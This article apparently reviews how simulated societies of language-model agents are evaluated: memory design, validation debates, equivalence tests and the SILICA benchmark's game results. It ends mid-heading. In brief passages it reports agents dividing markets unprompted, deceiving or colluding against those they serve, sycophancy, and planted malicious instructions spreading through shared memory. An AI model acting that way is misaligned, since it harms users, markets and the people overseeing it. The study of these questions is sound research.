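# Evaluating simulated societies of language models: reviews, benchmarks and disputes over fidelity, coordination and safety

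## What is a simulated society of language models, and what can be measured in it?

A simulated society of language models is a computer program in which several language models act in a shared setting. They may talk, trade, vote or play a game for points, and what one of them does changes what the others see or can do next. Researchers call each participant an agent. An agent is a language model with a role, a memory and a set of allowed actions, and the program queries it repeatedly during the simulation. Some researchers use these societies as substitutes for groups of people, because recruiting people is slow and expensive and it would be wrong to put them through certain experiments. Others want to know how AI systems behave together. Both kinds of study need a way to judge whether their results are meaningful, and a growing number of reviews and benchmarks address that question.

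### One round, step by step

The best-known example is Smallville, a small town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated with twenty-five agents in *Generative Agents*. Each agent started from a persona, a text describing who it is. John Lin's one-paragraph persona describes a man who keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory, and has known the old couple next door for a few years. The program split this paragraph at the semicolons and stored each piece as one of John's first memories.

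The simulation then runs as a loop. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) formalizes this loop and separates steps that many programs combine. First, a visibility rule determines what each agent observes, such as nearby people and objects in Smallville or the posts selected by a feed on a simulated social network. A scheduler then picks the agents that may act in this round. For each of them, the program prompts the language model with the agent's observation and relevant memories, and the model generates an action. Li and Tao write this as a ~ P(· | o, m; ℓ), meaning that the action a is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the observation o, the memory m and the configuration ℓ (the model, the prompt template and any tools). The same prompt can therefore produce different actions on different occasions. The program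 next records what happened in the agents' memories. Finally, it updates the shared environment, for example by turning off a stove or adding 20 points to a common fund, and the next round's observations are drawn from this updated environment.

A run is one execution of the loop from the first round to the last. A seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, and researchers can use it to repeat a run or vary it on purpose.

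Memory takes the most engineering. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to put everything relevant into the prompt, and two days in Smallville generated more events than a prompt could hold in 2023. Park and colleagues gave every stored memory a score with three parts. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the language model's own rating of the memory from 1 to 10 (cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance is the memory's similarity to the present situation. The program scaled the parts to the same range, added them up and put the top-ranked memories into the prompt. Two or three times a game day, it also had the model draw general conclusions from recent events and stored these as further memories. When the agent Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour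 with, he named a dormitory neighbour he merely passed often if he had no such conclusions in memory, and Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he did.

Park and colleagues then gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. The loop generated the events that followed. Isabella invited the people she met, Maria helped decorate the café and invited Klaus, and five agents turned up at the right time. Verbs like "invited" are shorthand here and don't imply human-like agency, as Park and colleagues say in a footnote.

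### From hand-written rules to generated text

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of agents on a grid and had each agent move if too few of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Even mild preferences produced sharply segregated neighbourhoods. Agent-based modelling, the method that grew from such work, spread in the 1990s with cheap computers and acquired its own journal and association. But its agents still followed if-then rules written by hand, and from about 2010 data-driven social science overtook it. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) dates the method's unexpected return to the Smallville paper, in which one sentence to one agent was enough to produce a party that a game designer would previously have had to script for dozens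 of characters.

Critics of the older field complained that modellers chose rules that seemed sensible and trusted output that looked right, and the same complaint applies to simulated societies of language models. Journals began to demand more: calibration, which means tuning a model's parameters to data; validation, which means checking that its output is accurate enough for the intended use; and sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions and reporting whether the result changes. These demands proved hard to meet. The computation needed for a sensitivity analysis grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Quite different rules can also produce the same pattern, so a match shows only that a mechanism could have produced it. Schelling's grid shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but real segregation also has explanations that the grid leaves out, such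 as discriminatory lending. Other researchers nearly always failed when they tried to replicate published models, and they traced some findings to software bugs.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, summarises the resulting guidance: researchers should state the target, state the tolerance, and report how far the result depends on choices that are not part of the theory. Using language models answers the old objection that the agents are too simple, but it makes this guidance harder to follow. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) points out that behaviour now depends on prompts, personas, memory and the choice of model, and each of these is one more thing to vary. The work is also circular, because calibration assumes a sound design, but a researcher can judge the design only at a particular setting of its parameters.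 These difficulties help explain why reviewers regard validation as the field's central problem.

### Two purposes

How a simulation should be judged depends on its purpose. Li and Tao limit their argument to agents that serve as proxies for human individuals, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the same scope. Simulations with this purpose are judged against human behaviour, so if people punish cheats and the agents do not, the simulation is wrong.

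The other purpose is to study groups of AI agents in their own right. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that these groups deserve their own science because agents now trade, negotiate and post on behalf of users. If such agents divide a market between them where human sellers would have competed, that is a real finding about the agents, and one a regulator would want to know, rather than a modelling error. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which models with rival profit goals divided markets without being told to.

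Lee and colleagues set a high standard for the word "society". The agents must have their own objectives, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. They think no existing system qualifies. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents, but the public record isn't enough to tell how far users steer what their agents post. Two agents playing ten rounds of a game would fall well short. Most researchers use the word more loosely, for any group of agents whose actions change what the others see or can do, and most of the evidence is about societies in this looser sense.

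Keeping the purposes apart matters because the same result can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Agents that share more generously than people do are poor stand-ins for people but may be excellent collaborators. Similarly, a close match with human bargaining doesn't show that deployed agents will behave well, since humans also cheat.

Teams of agents that exist to finish a job, such as writing software, are hard to place in this scheme. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) excludes them from social simulation, and Lee and colleagues say they are not societies, because a planner, a coder and a reviewer all serve a single goal. But they are still groups of AI agents, and much of what researchers know about coordination comes from studying them.

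### Three levels, five criteria

Researchers can measure a simulated society at three levels, which Ye and colleagues call micro, meso and macro. The micro level concerns individuals, such as whether John Lin's answers fit his persona. The meso level concerns interaction, such as whether Isabella's invitation reaches Klaus through Maria, and the macro level concerns collective outcomes, such as attendance at the party. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses similar terms to classify whole simulations rather than levels of measurement. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. Li and Tao argue that believable individuals need not add up to a realistic society, since the outcome also depends on who sees what and who acts when. Conversely, Ye and colleagues describe a simulated network that splits into the same opposed camps in every run, even though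 many of its members end up in different camps from run to run.

The five criteria apply across these levels. Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches recorded human behaviour. To measure it, a researcher needs a human anchor, meaning a published result from human participants, and a decision about how close is close enough. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets that margin in advance and then checks whether the difference falls within it. This is stricter than the usual test for a significant difference, which can easily miss a difference when the sample is small or noisy.

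The second criterion, reasoning structure, concerns the reasoning that leads from a situation to an action. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, start from the fact that different reasoning can produce the same behaviour. Two people may refuse the same offer, one out of anger and the other as a bargaining tactic, and an apology would change only the angry person's mind. A simulation that reproduces the refusals but gets the reasons wrong will mislead anyone who uses it to choose a remedy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that simulating a society requires simulating thought. They say an agent's beliefs should be traceable to causes and should change when a relevant assumption changes. They accept that people are muddled and often invent their reasons afterwards, and ask only that an agent's contradictions arise in some intelligible way, as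 human ones do.

Consistency means that an agent stays the same character from one scene to the next, with beliefs that develop instead of resetting at each prompt. Robustness applies to a whole study and means that its findings survive reasonable changes to how the simulation is built. A simulation can look realistic without being robust, and Ye and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly checked whether simulations look realistic.

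Members of a group coordinate when they fit their actions together to achieve something they could not achieve separately. Coordination is easiest to score when everyone wants the same thing. In a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, the score also has to show who gained at whose expense.

Safety concerns the harm that a group of agents does or lets happen. This includes deception and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of those they serve or affect. Lee and colleagues stress that a population can behave badly even when each member has passed its tests alone. Safety can also conflict with coordination, since agents that fix prices together are coordinating well.

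### Four games

Much of the measuring uses a few games from experimental economics, whose rules say exactly what each choice is worth.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), but both players score less when both defect than when both cooperate. Ye and colleagues and Bin Tareaf both have their agents play ten rounds, so steady cooperation earns each player 30 points, steady defection earns 10, and taking turns exploiting each other earns 25. Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can retaliate, but cooperation can break down when both know which round is the last. Nobody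 can retaliate after round ten, so a selfish player defects in that round. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so a selfish player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 100 points, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing, but real responders sometimes reject positive offers.

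Players in the naming game have no conflicting interests. The program pairs agents at random, each proposes a name from a common pool, and both score if the names match. No agent sees the whole population, so a shared convention can only emerge from many separate meetings. Bin Tareaf uses 24 agents, ten names and a memory of the last five meetings, and counts a convention as established once 95% of the latest 50 meetings produce a match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), tried pools ranging from two names to the whole alphabet.

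The public goods game is about paying for something that everyone enjoys. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with human participants, four players receive 20 points each per round and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common project. Every point in the project pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever gave it. A player's payoff is therefore

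20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Suppose for simplicity that each player gives either everything or nothing.

| Other players who give all 20 | Payoff for giving 20 | Payoff for giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row the player who gives nothing is 12 points better off. A player who contributes a point gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other players do. But the group gains 0.6, because the same point returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in total. Four selfish players therefore keep their points and finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32.

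People follow neither the selfish calculation nor the generous one. In Fehr and Gächter's groups, contributions fell over ten rounds, and 53 to 75 percent of participants gave nothing in the last one. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions held at 50 to 95 percent of the endowment. Bin Tareaf's agents can also punish, but the rates differ, so punishment in the two studies can be compared only loosely. An agent spends one point to remove three, whereas each step in the human experiment removed a tenth of the target's earnings and cost more the further the punisher went.

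All five criteria apply to this game. To test fidelity, a researcher would check whether the agents' contributions start near half the endowment and then decline, as people's do. To test reasoning, the researcher could take an agent that says it gives because the others are generous, make the others stingy, and see whether it still gives. To be consistent, an agent with a selfish persona would have to remain selfish through all ten rounds. The measure of coordination is how much of the possible gain the group secures, given that it earns 80 points a round when nobody gives and 128 when everybody does. In a version where the players can exchange messages, a safety test would look for agents that promise to contribute and then keep their points, or for three agents that agree to punish the fourth however much it gives.

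## What do the main reviews cover, and where do they disagree?

Surveys appeared almost as soon as researchers began building these simulations, and the early ones described the field more than they evaluated it. In 2024, Guo and colleagues surveyed multi-agent systems built on language models, and Gao and colleagues surveyed the use of language models in agent-based modelling. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Gao and colleagues' survey as mainly an account of technical possibilities and applications.

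In the same year, Mou and colleagues divided simulations into three kinds. Individual simulation imitates one person or one demographic group and involves no interaction. Scenario simulation gathers a few specialised agents around a task, such as writing software or reviewing a paper. Society simulation uses larger and more varied populations to study, for example, how opinions spread. A simulation of one person can include a long personal history, while a simulation of thousands has to describe each person in less detail. Mou and colleagues also treat individual simulation as the foundation for the other two kinds, but later reviewers disagree about how far the other two can rely on it.

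### Thirty-five simulations and how their makers checked them

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the journal version of their review of agent-based modelling, mainly assesses how researchers test whether their simulations are any good. In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 209 papers. They then looked for more in reference lists, including those of Guo's and Mou's surveys. They kept a study only if language models generated the behaviour of several agents, the agents influenced one another, and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour. This left 35 studies. One person classified them all, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation.

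The most common test, and the main one in 14 studies, was a comparison with some well-known social pattern. In one simulated epidemic, agents stayed at home or quarantined themselves, and the researchers noted that people had done much the same during COVID-19. Twelve studies relied mainly on judges, who might be the researchers, paid online workers or other language models, to rate how believable the agents were. Another twelve compared the agents with human data. In one of these, the researchers gave agents part of the purchase history of real Amazon customers and checked whether they went on to buy what the customers had bought. Only a few studies relied mainly on comparison with an earlier model or on checks of internal consistency. (The counts overlap, because some studies had more than one main test.)

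Believability ratings and loose comparisons with known patterns establish face validity, which means that a simulation looks right to the people judging it. Of the 35 studies, 22 used it as their main evidence and 15 had no other kind. Larooij and Törnberg accept it only as a first check. Untrained readers struggle to tell generated text from human text, even though computer analysis easily finds that the models' conversations are longer, more polite and more articulate. Readers' failure to tell the two apart may therefore reflect their limited ability to spot differences more than the agents' realism.

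Comparing simulations with human data is better, but researchers often compare the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm changes what people share, researchers need to check the agents' sharing against human sharing. Showing that the agents' posts are written in the style of real posts doesn't help much. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask that the test match the simulation's purpose, use human data or preregistered experiments, and give a result that holds across several runs.

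Most of the 35 studies fail on the last point because they report a single run. Larooij and Törnberg partly blame cost. In their example, 100 agents each take part in 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which makes 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 input and 100 output tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, one run cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Varying two parameters over ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. On the stronger GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so by their own figures the same exercise would cost $100,000, though they say half a million. These prices explain why few researchers explore many parameter settings, but not why most studies report a single run, since ten runs on the cheapest model would have cost $50.

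Larooij and Törnberg think that language models make most of the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. Anyone can read a hand-written rule, but nobody can work out from a model's billions of parameters why it gave a particular answer. Models portray some social groups as exaggerated stereotypes. Their training data include the social science literature, so a familiar pattern in the output may simply reproduce a published finding. Their output can also become erratic in situations unlike anything in the training data, such as an unprecedented crisis. Those are often the situations people most want to simulate.

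Researchers who built older models earned trust either by tying them closely to data or, like Schelling, by keeping them so simple that a reader could follow exactly how the result came about. According to Larooij and Törnberg, simulations built on language models currently do neither, because they are too opaque to work as thought experiments and too loosely tied to data to count as empirical findings. Larooij and Törnberg still consider these simulations useful for trying out ideas quickly in the early stages of theorising.

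### The case for using simulations now

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are far more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They reviewed 53 studies that compared the output of language models with particular sets of human data. The work is scattered across disciplines and goes by many names, so they did not use a database search to find the studies and may have missed some. They name five problems and argue that all are tractable.

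The first problem is a lack of diversity. In the 11–20 game, each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20. The second problem is bias, meaning systematic error about particular social groups, which can arise from good intentions. About 90 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were men in 2024, so a model trained to avoid stereotypes might wrongly simulate half of them as women. The third is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. It may explain why GPT-4 is more trusting than people in trust games, and why its level of trust changes when the prompt tells it to trust the other player.

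The remaining two problems are harder. Alienness means producing human-like results through mechanisms that are not human-like. In personality tests, for instance, models reproduce the broad patterns but get individual items wrong. Generalisation means staying accurate outside the range of existing data, and results so far are mixed. GPT-3, whose training data ended in October 2019, generated the opinions on masks and lockdowns that American liberals and conservatives later came to hold. But models were poor at predicting what people would pay for toothpaste in flavours that nobody sells.

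Anthis and colleagues call these problems tractable, pointing out that most studies used simple prompts and ignored most of the available methods for improving accuracy. A researcher can put a long interview with a real person in the prompt, ask the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role, or train it further on data from human experiments. Some results were already strong. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the measured average effects at 0.91 after an adjustment for sampling error, compared with 0.84 for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91 percent of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 percent. The predictions were much weaker for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. In another study, models given two-hour interviews with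 1,052 Americans predicted their survey answers 85 percent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues concede that this result may be less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the most common answer to each question also works well.

They conclude that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies, which help design a study with human participants, and for exploratory studies, which look for ideas worth testing. A false lead does little harm in such studies. Replacing human participants altogether would require better models and methods.

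The seemingly opposite verdicts of Anthis and colleagues and of Larooij and Törnberg rest on largely different evidence. Only one study, on trust games, appears in both of their lists. Anthis and colleagues deliberately concentrate on people simulated one at a time, as in a survey, while Larooij and Törnberg deliberately exclude such studies, including the one with the 1,052 interviews. Both could therefore be right, because language models might predict individual survey answers well while simulated societies remain mostly untested. Their recommendations for present use are close, since both allow exploration. They disagree about whether success with individuals is a reason to expect success with groups.

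### From believable individuals to believable societies

Li and Tao respond directly to Anthis and colleagues on that question, attributing to them the view that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic collective behaviour on their own. This slightly overstates what Anthis and colleagues wrote, which is that complex simulations will probably depend on getting individual responses right. Accurate individual responses could be necessary for realistic collective behaviour without being sufficient.

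Li and Tao's own argument has two parts. The first is that an agent can play a role well without deciding as a person in that role would. A short persona leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills the gaps, often with stereotypes. Convincing text can't show how the agent decides. Further training helps the agent describe its motives in the right style, but the agent may still fail to act on them when incentives change.

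The second part concerns everything outside the agents. Suppose a platform wants to know what happens if it shows false stories to fewer users. If the simulated agents only exchange messages, there is no feed to adjust, so the researcher would have to write the policy into the prompts and would learn only how agents react to being told about it. Li and Tao find a similar mistake in how simulations start. If every agent's prompt mentions a new law, every agent knows about it from the start, whereas real people hear of a law at different times or never, so the simulated reaction depends on a choice the researcher may not have noticed making.

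Li and Tao recommend writing the environment as explicit code that outsiders can inspect. Evaluators should then change one mechanism at a time and check that the outcome moves in a sensible direction. They should also change things that ought not to matter, such as the phrasing of a prompt, and check that the conclusion stays the same. One objection is that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of the old models, so that the language model only adds a story to results the rules have already fixed. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but reply that a simulation without explicit rules still has assumptions in its prompts and schedules, where nobody can examine them.

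Taillandier and colleagues review a larger and more recent body of work on the same problem. For the October 2026 version of their review, they searched Scopus in August 2026, added candidates found with the help of a language model, and kept 74 studies out of 1,322 records. Again, a single researcher did the main screening. They describe a "micro-to-macro validity gap" that arises when small faults in individual agents spread through their interactions. These faults can grow, as when one agent's invented fact enters the memories of its neighbours. They can also make agents more alike, as when agents with different personas drift towards the same polite, moderate opinions. A reader may mistake the resulting consensus for a social phenomenon when it reflects how the model was trained.

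Their other term, the "fluency fallacy", names a fault in the people who assess simulations. Assessors fail to separate valid decisions from invalid ones because the agents explain both so well. Taillandier and colleagues suggest a way to measure it. Assessors score how plausible each decision looks, and an independent check establishes whether it was valid, for example whether an agent owned what it claimed to sell. The index is then

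FF = 1 − AUC,

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. Perfect assessors would score 0 and guessers 0.5, and a value above 0.5 would mean that the invalid decisions look more convincing. This is a proposal without any measurements yet, so nobody can say from it how badly fluent text misleads people. The remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway: show assessors a log of what the agents did and leave out the agents' explanations.

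Taillandier and colleagues also propose a test of whether interaction between agents affects the collective outcome. A researcher replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that ignore each other and choose at random, with the same overall frequencies as the original agents. If an equivalence test finds the same collective outcome, the original agents' conversations do not help explain it.

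### What the reviews leave out

| Review | Scope | Method | Main criteria | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Individuals, task teams and societies | Broad survey | Fidelity, some coordination | Maps the field |
| Larooij and Törnberg | Interacting agents that imitate people | Database search, 35 studies | Fidelity, robustness | Validation unsolved; exploratory use possible |
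| Anthis and colleagues | Mostly people simulated singly | 53 studies, no database search | Fidelity, heterogeneity, reasoning | Promising; pilot and exploratory use now |
| Li and Tao | Agents as proxies in collective simulations | Position paper | Fidelity, reasoning, robustness | Agents alone are not yet sufficient |
| Taillandier and colleagues | Agents as decision-makers in social simulations | Database search and other sources, 74 studies | Fidelity, consistency, robustness, some safety | Depends on the use; precise forecasts unsupported |

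Fidelity is the main topic in the table, partly because of how reviewers selected their material. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies in which agents mainly complete tasks, and Taillandier and colleagues excluded purely technical work on optimising groups of agents, so both reviews leave out much of the research on coordination. Mou and colleagues do cover teams of agents working on tasks, which they classify as scenario simulations. On fidelity itself, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 studies, found that researchers check averages more often than the spread around them.

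The reviews give even less attention to safety. Anthis and colleagues discuss the misuse of simulations, such as political messages that appear to come from real people, but not harm that arises between agents. Taillandier and colleagues go furthest, describing how a malicious instruction planted in one agent's input may spread through messages and shared memory, and how agents that cooperate with others built on the same model may behave differently when mixed with agents built on other models. But they worry mainly that such disturbances make a simulation impossible to reproduce. They also object that safety training suppresses realistic conflict, which is a fair complaint when agents are meant to simulate people but an odd one when somebody intends to deploy them.

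*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) covers how agents that do practical work are tested, from their basic abilities to complete benchmarks. It lists safety and robustness among the gaps that researchers still have to fill.

### Does prediction count as evidence?

None of these reviewers thinks plausibility is enough to support a scientific claim. Taillandier and colleagues accept it for educational games and training exercises, which aim to engage the player, as long as something keeps the agents from teaching false facts. The reviewers disagree more sharply about successful prediction. Anthis and colleagues regard predicting new human data as the most direct test of whether a simulation generalises. Li and Tao argue that matching aggregate human results should not be considered enough, because a simulation can match them for the wrong reasons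 and then fail when conditions change.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, separates prediction from substitution. A simulation predicts well if its output matches what people do. To substitute for people, it must also capture the process that produces their behaviour, and the researcher needs an argument for believing that it does, which the paper calls an identification strategy. The paper objects only to simulations that lack one. On this view, GPT-4's record with survey experiments is a good reason to use it to choose which message to test next, but not to skip the human participants. That record supports claims about simulated societies even less, because the people in those experiments were answering a survey, not reacting to one another.

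### Expand or standardise first?

New studies keep appearing while the reviews still disagree. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Many are surely loose matches, but even a small fraction of them would be too many to check by hand.

*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, another position paper from 2026, calls for the field to shift from expansion to consolidation. It notes that simulations are spreading in fields such as policy analysis and epidemiology, and warns that institutions may start to rely on unvalidated simulators in high-stakes areas. It proposes shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation procedures, organised around specific problems so that researchers can learn when a simulation is useful. Anthis and colleagues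 also want better evaluation, but they would develop it while simulations are being used, partly because they expect the largest improvements to come from new models, which could soon make a standard built around the weaknesses of earlier ones out of date.

Larooij and Törnberg are cautious about standards for a different reason. Agent-based modellers proposed many over the years, but few caught on. Each model served its own purpose, and a common framework would have removed the flexibility that made the method attractive. Benchmarks for simulated societies could also fail to catch on unless journals or funders insist on them.

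Taillandier and colleagues make a more modest proposal, a minimum standard for exploratory work. The qualitative result should persist across seeds, survive paraphrased prompts and appear in more than one family of models, and the study should end with a claim that others can test on people. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because it applies to the one scientific use that nearly everyone accepts. Most of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg examined would not meet it as reported, because they describe a single run, which cannot show that a result persists across seeds. Anthis and colleagues also recommend preregistering the simulation's prediction before collecting the human data, ideally alongside a forecast by human experts. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this.

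## Do simulated societies reproduce the results of human experiments?

Bin Tareaf built a benchmark called SILICA to test whether simulated societies reproduce the results of human experiments, and it meets several of the reviewers' demands. He deposited the human anchors, the margins and the analysis code in a public archive on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, then played five sets of games over 9,115 runs. Each society consisted of copies of one model. The agents often started as people do but almost never continued that way.

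Four of the five sets are the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the naming game and the 11–20 game. The fifth covers bargaining and contains the ultimatum game, the dictator game (one player decides how much to give another, who has no say) and the trust game (one player sends money, which grows on the way, and the other decides how much to return). Most of the anchors come from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, but three rest on a single experiment. The human participants were mostly at universities in Europe, North America and Israel, so agents that miss an anchor might still resemble people elsewhere.

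### How close is close enough?

The results of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, show how the equivalence test works. Over 30 runs, its agents put on average 0.55 of their endowment into the common project in the first round, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The human anchor is 0.50 and the margin is 0.10. The difference is therefore 0.05, but 30 runs leave some uncertainty about it, which a 90 percent confidence interval expresses:

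0.05 ± 1.70 × 0.10/√30 = 0.05 ± 0.03.

The 1.70 comes from the t distribution for 30 runs. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5 percent each. The difference plausibly lies between 0.02 and 0.08, which is entirely within the range from −0.10 to 0.10, so the model passes. In an ordinary significance test on the same numbers, the agents would differ significantly from people, because the interval excludes zero. Both results are right because the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

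By the last round, the same agents contribute 0.97 of their endowment, compared with the human anchor of 0.15. The difference of 0.82 is eight times the margin, so the model fails.

The margin of 0.10 is Bin Tareaf's judgement, and it affects some results more than others. Qwen2.5-7B contributes 0.40 in the first round, exactly at the limit, and passes only because the limit itself is allowed. With the margin of 0.05 that Bin Tareaf uses for ultimatum offers, only about half of the eight models that pass in the first round would still do so, judging by the published means and standard deviations. The failures in the last round depend much less on the margin. The model that comes closest, Qwen3-32B, ends by contributing nothing, so the margin would have to be 0.15 before even one model passed.

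An average can also match when the behaviour behind it does not. Qwen3-14B contributes 0.50 in practically every run, which gives it a perfect score on a quantity that varies a great deal among people. For the 11–20 game, Bin Tareaf therefore compares whole distributions of choices, using the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move the agents' choices along the number line to turn their distribution into the human one. To compute it, one takes the share of choices at or below each number, for agents and for people, and adds up the absolute gaps between the two:

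W = Σ |F_agents(x) − F_people(x)|.

Bin Tareaf then divides by 9, the distance from 11 to 20, so that the largest possible value is 1.

Suppose half the people choose 17 and half choose 19. A measure that counted only exact matches would give a score of zero both to agents that always choose 20 and to agents that always choose 11, but the agents at 20 are much closer to the people. To match the human choices, half of their choices would have to move three steps and half one step, an average of 2, which gives a distance of 2/9, or 0.22. For the agents at 11, the average is 7 steps and the distance is 0.78.

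The real distances range from 0.062 for Qwen3-32B, where the average choice would have to move by about half a number, to 0.637 for Qwen3-4B, where it would have to move by nearly six. In this game, the distance shrinks steadily as the Qwen3 models get larger, but that pattern doesn't hold in the other games.

### Human beginnings, other endings

| Outcome | Human anchor | Margin | Models that match |
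|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 0.50 of endowment | ±0.10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 0.15 of endowment | ±0.10 | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 of the total | ±0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 0.28 of the total | ±0.05 | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.20 to 0.50 of choices | none beyond the range | 0 of 12 |
| Convention in the naming game | always forms | most runs | 10 of 12 |

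In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperate in at least 73 percent of rounds and the other two in at most 7 percent. Humans cooperate at a rate in between, and no model comes close to it. Even two models of the same size from the same company can differ this much. Qwen1.5-7B cooperates in 7 percent of rounds and its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, in all of them. A study that generalized about "language-model agents" from one of these two models would reach the opposite conclusion from a study that used the other.

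In the public goods game, the models differ from people in both how much they give and how their giving changes. People give less as the rounds go by, but seven of the eleven models give more, three end exactly where they began, and only Qwen3-32B declines, from 0.15 to 0. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple rule-based agent, a conditional cooperator, whose contribution depends on what the others gave. Contributions in groups of these agents fall from 0.48 to 0.07, much as they do among people. This comparison favors the rule a little, because economists derived it from people playing this kind of game. Under another simple rule, which repeats whatever earned high payoffs before, contributions hardly decline, though agents using it cooperate at a human rate (42 percent) in the prisoner's dilemma.

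*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found the same thing with Qwen2.5 models. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), sampling temperature, numerical precision, training and framing. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 points a round, while the models' average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 points a round. No combination reproduced the human decline. The two studies are only partly independent, because two of Bin Tareaf's models belong to the same family as Teo's.

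Teo's results also help explain the failure. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others had contributed on average, its own contribution rose with theirs about as steeply as people's do. So the model can produce conditional cooperation when asked directly, but a group of such agents doesn't produce the decline in contributions that usually goes with it. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of play suited to the type of game and don't revise it over the rounds. The flat curves fit that explanation, though the test shows only what the models do, not how they arrive at it.

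### Punishment that doesn't help

Fehr and Gächter's participants contributed far more when they could punish one another. In SILICA, allowing punishment lowers final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by up to 0.53 of the endowment. The typical model punishes in 97 percent of its runs, and contributions tend to fall further in models that spend more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Two models never punish, and their contributions do not change.

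Bin Tareaf interprets this as a group response to punishment that is the opposite of the human one. The correlation is striking, but it compares models with one another and doesn't show how an individual agent reacts after losing points. Four of the models also had almost no room to increase their contributions, because without punishment they already give between 97 and 100 percent of their endowment in the last round. People end up giving very little without punishment, so they have plenty of room to give more. In Teo's experiments, punishment made no difference.

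An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), suggests that the form of the institution matters. Its agents could choose to join a group whose members could reward as well as punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always chose that group, as people did in the original experiment, and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. But people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while the models' ratio of punishments to rewards was between 0 and 0.88. The agents reached a human level of cooperation by relying more on rewards than people did. SILICA gives agents no way to reward each other, which may be part of why its punishment option works so badly.

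### The same game in other words

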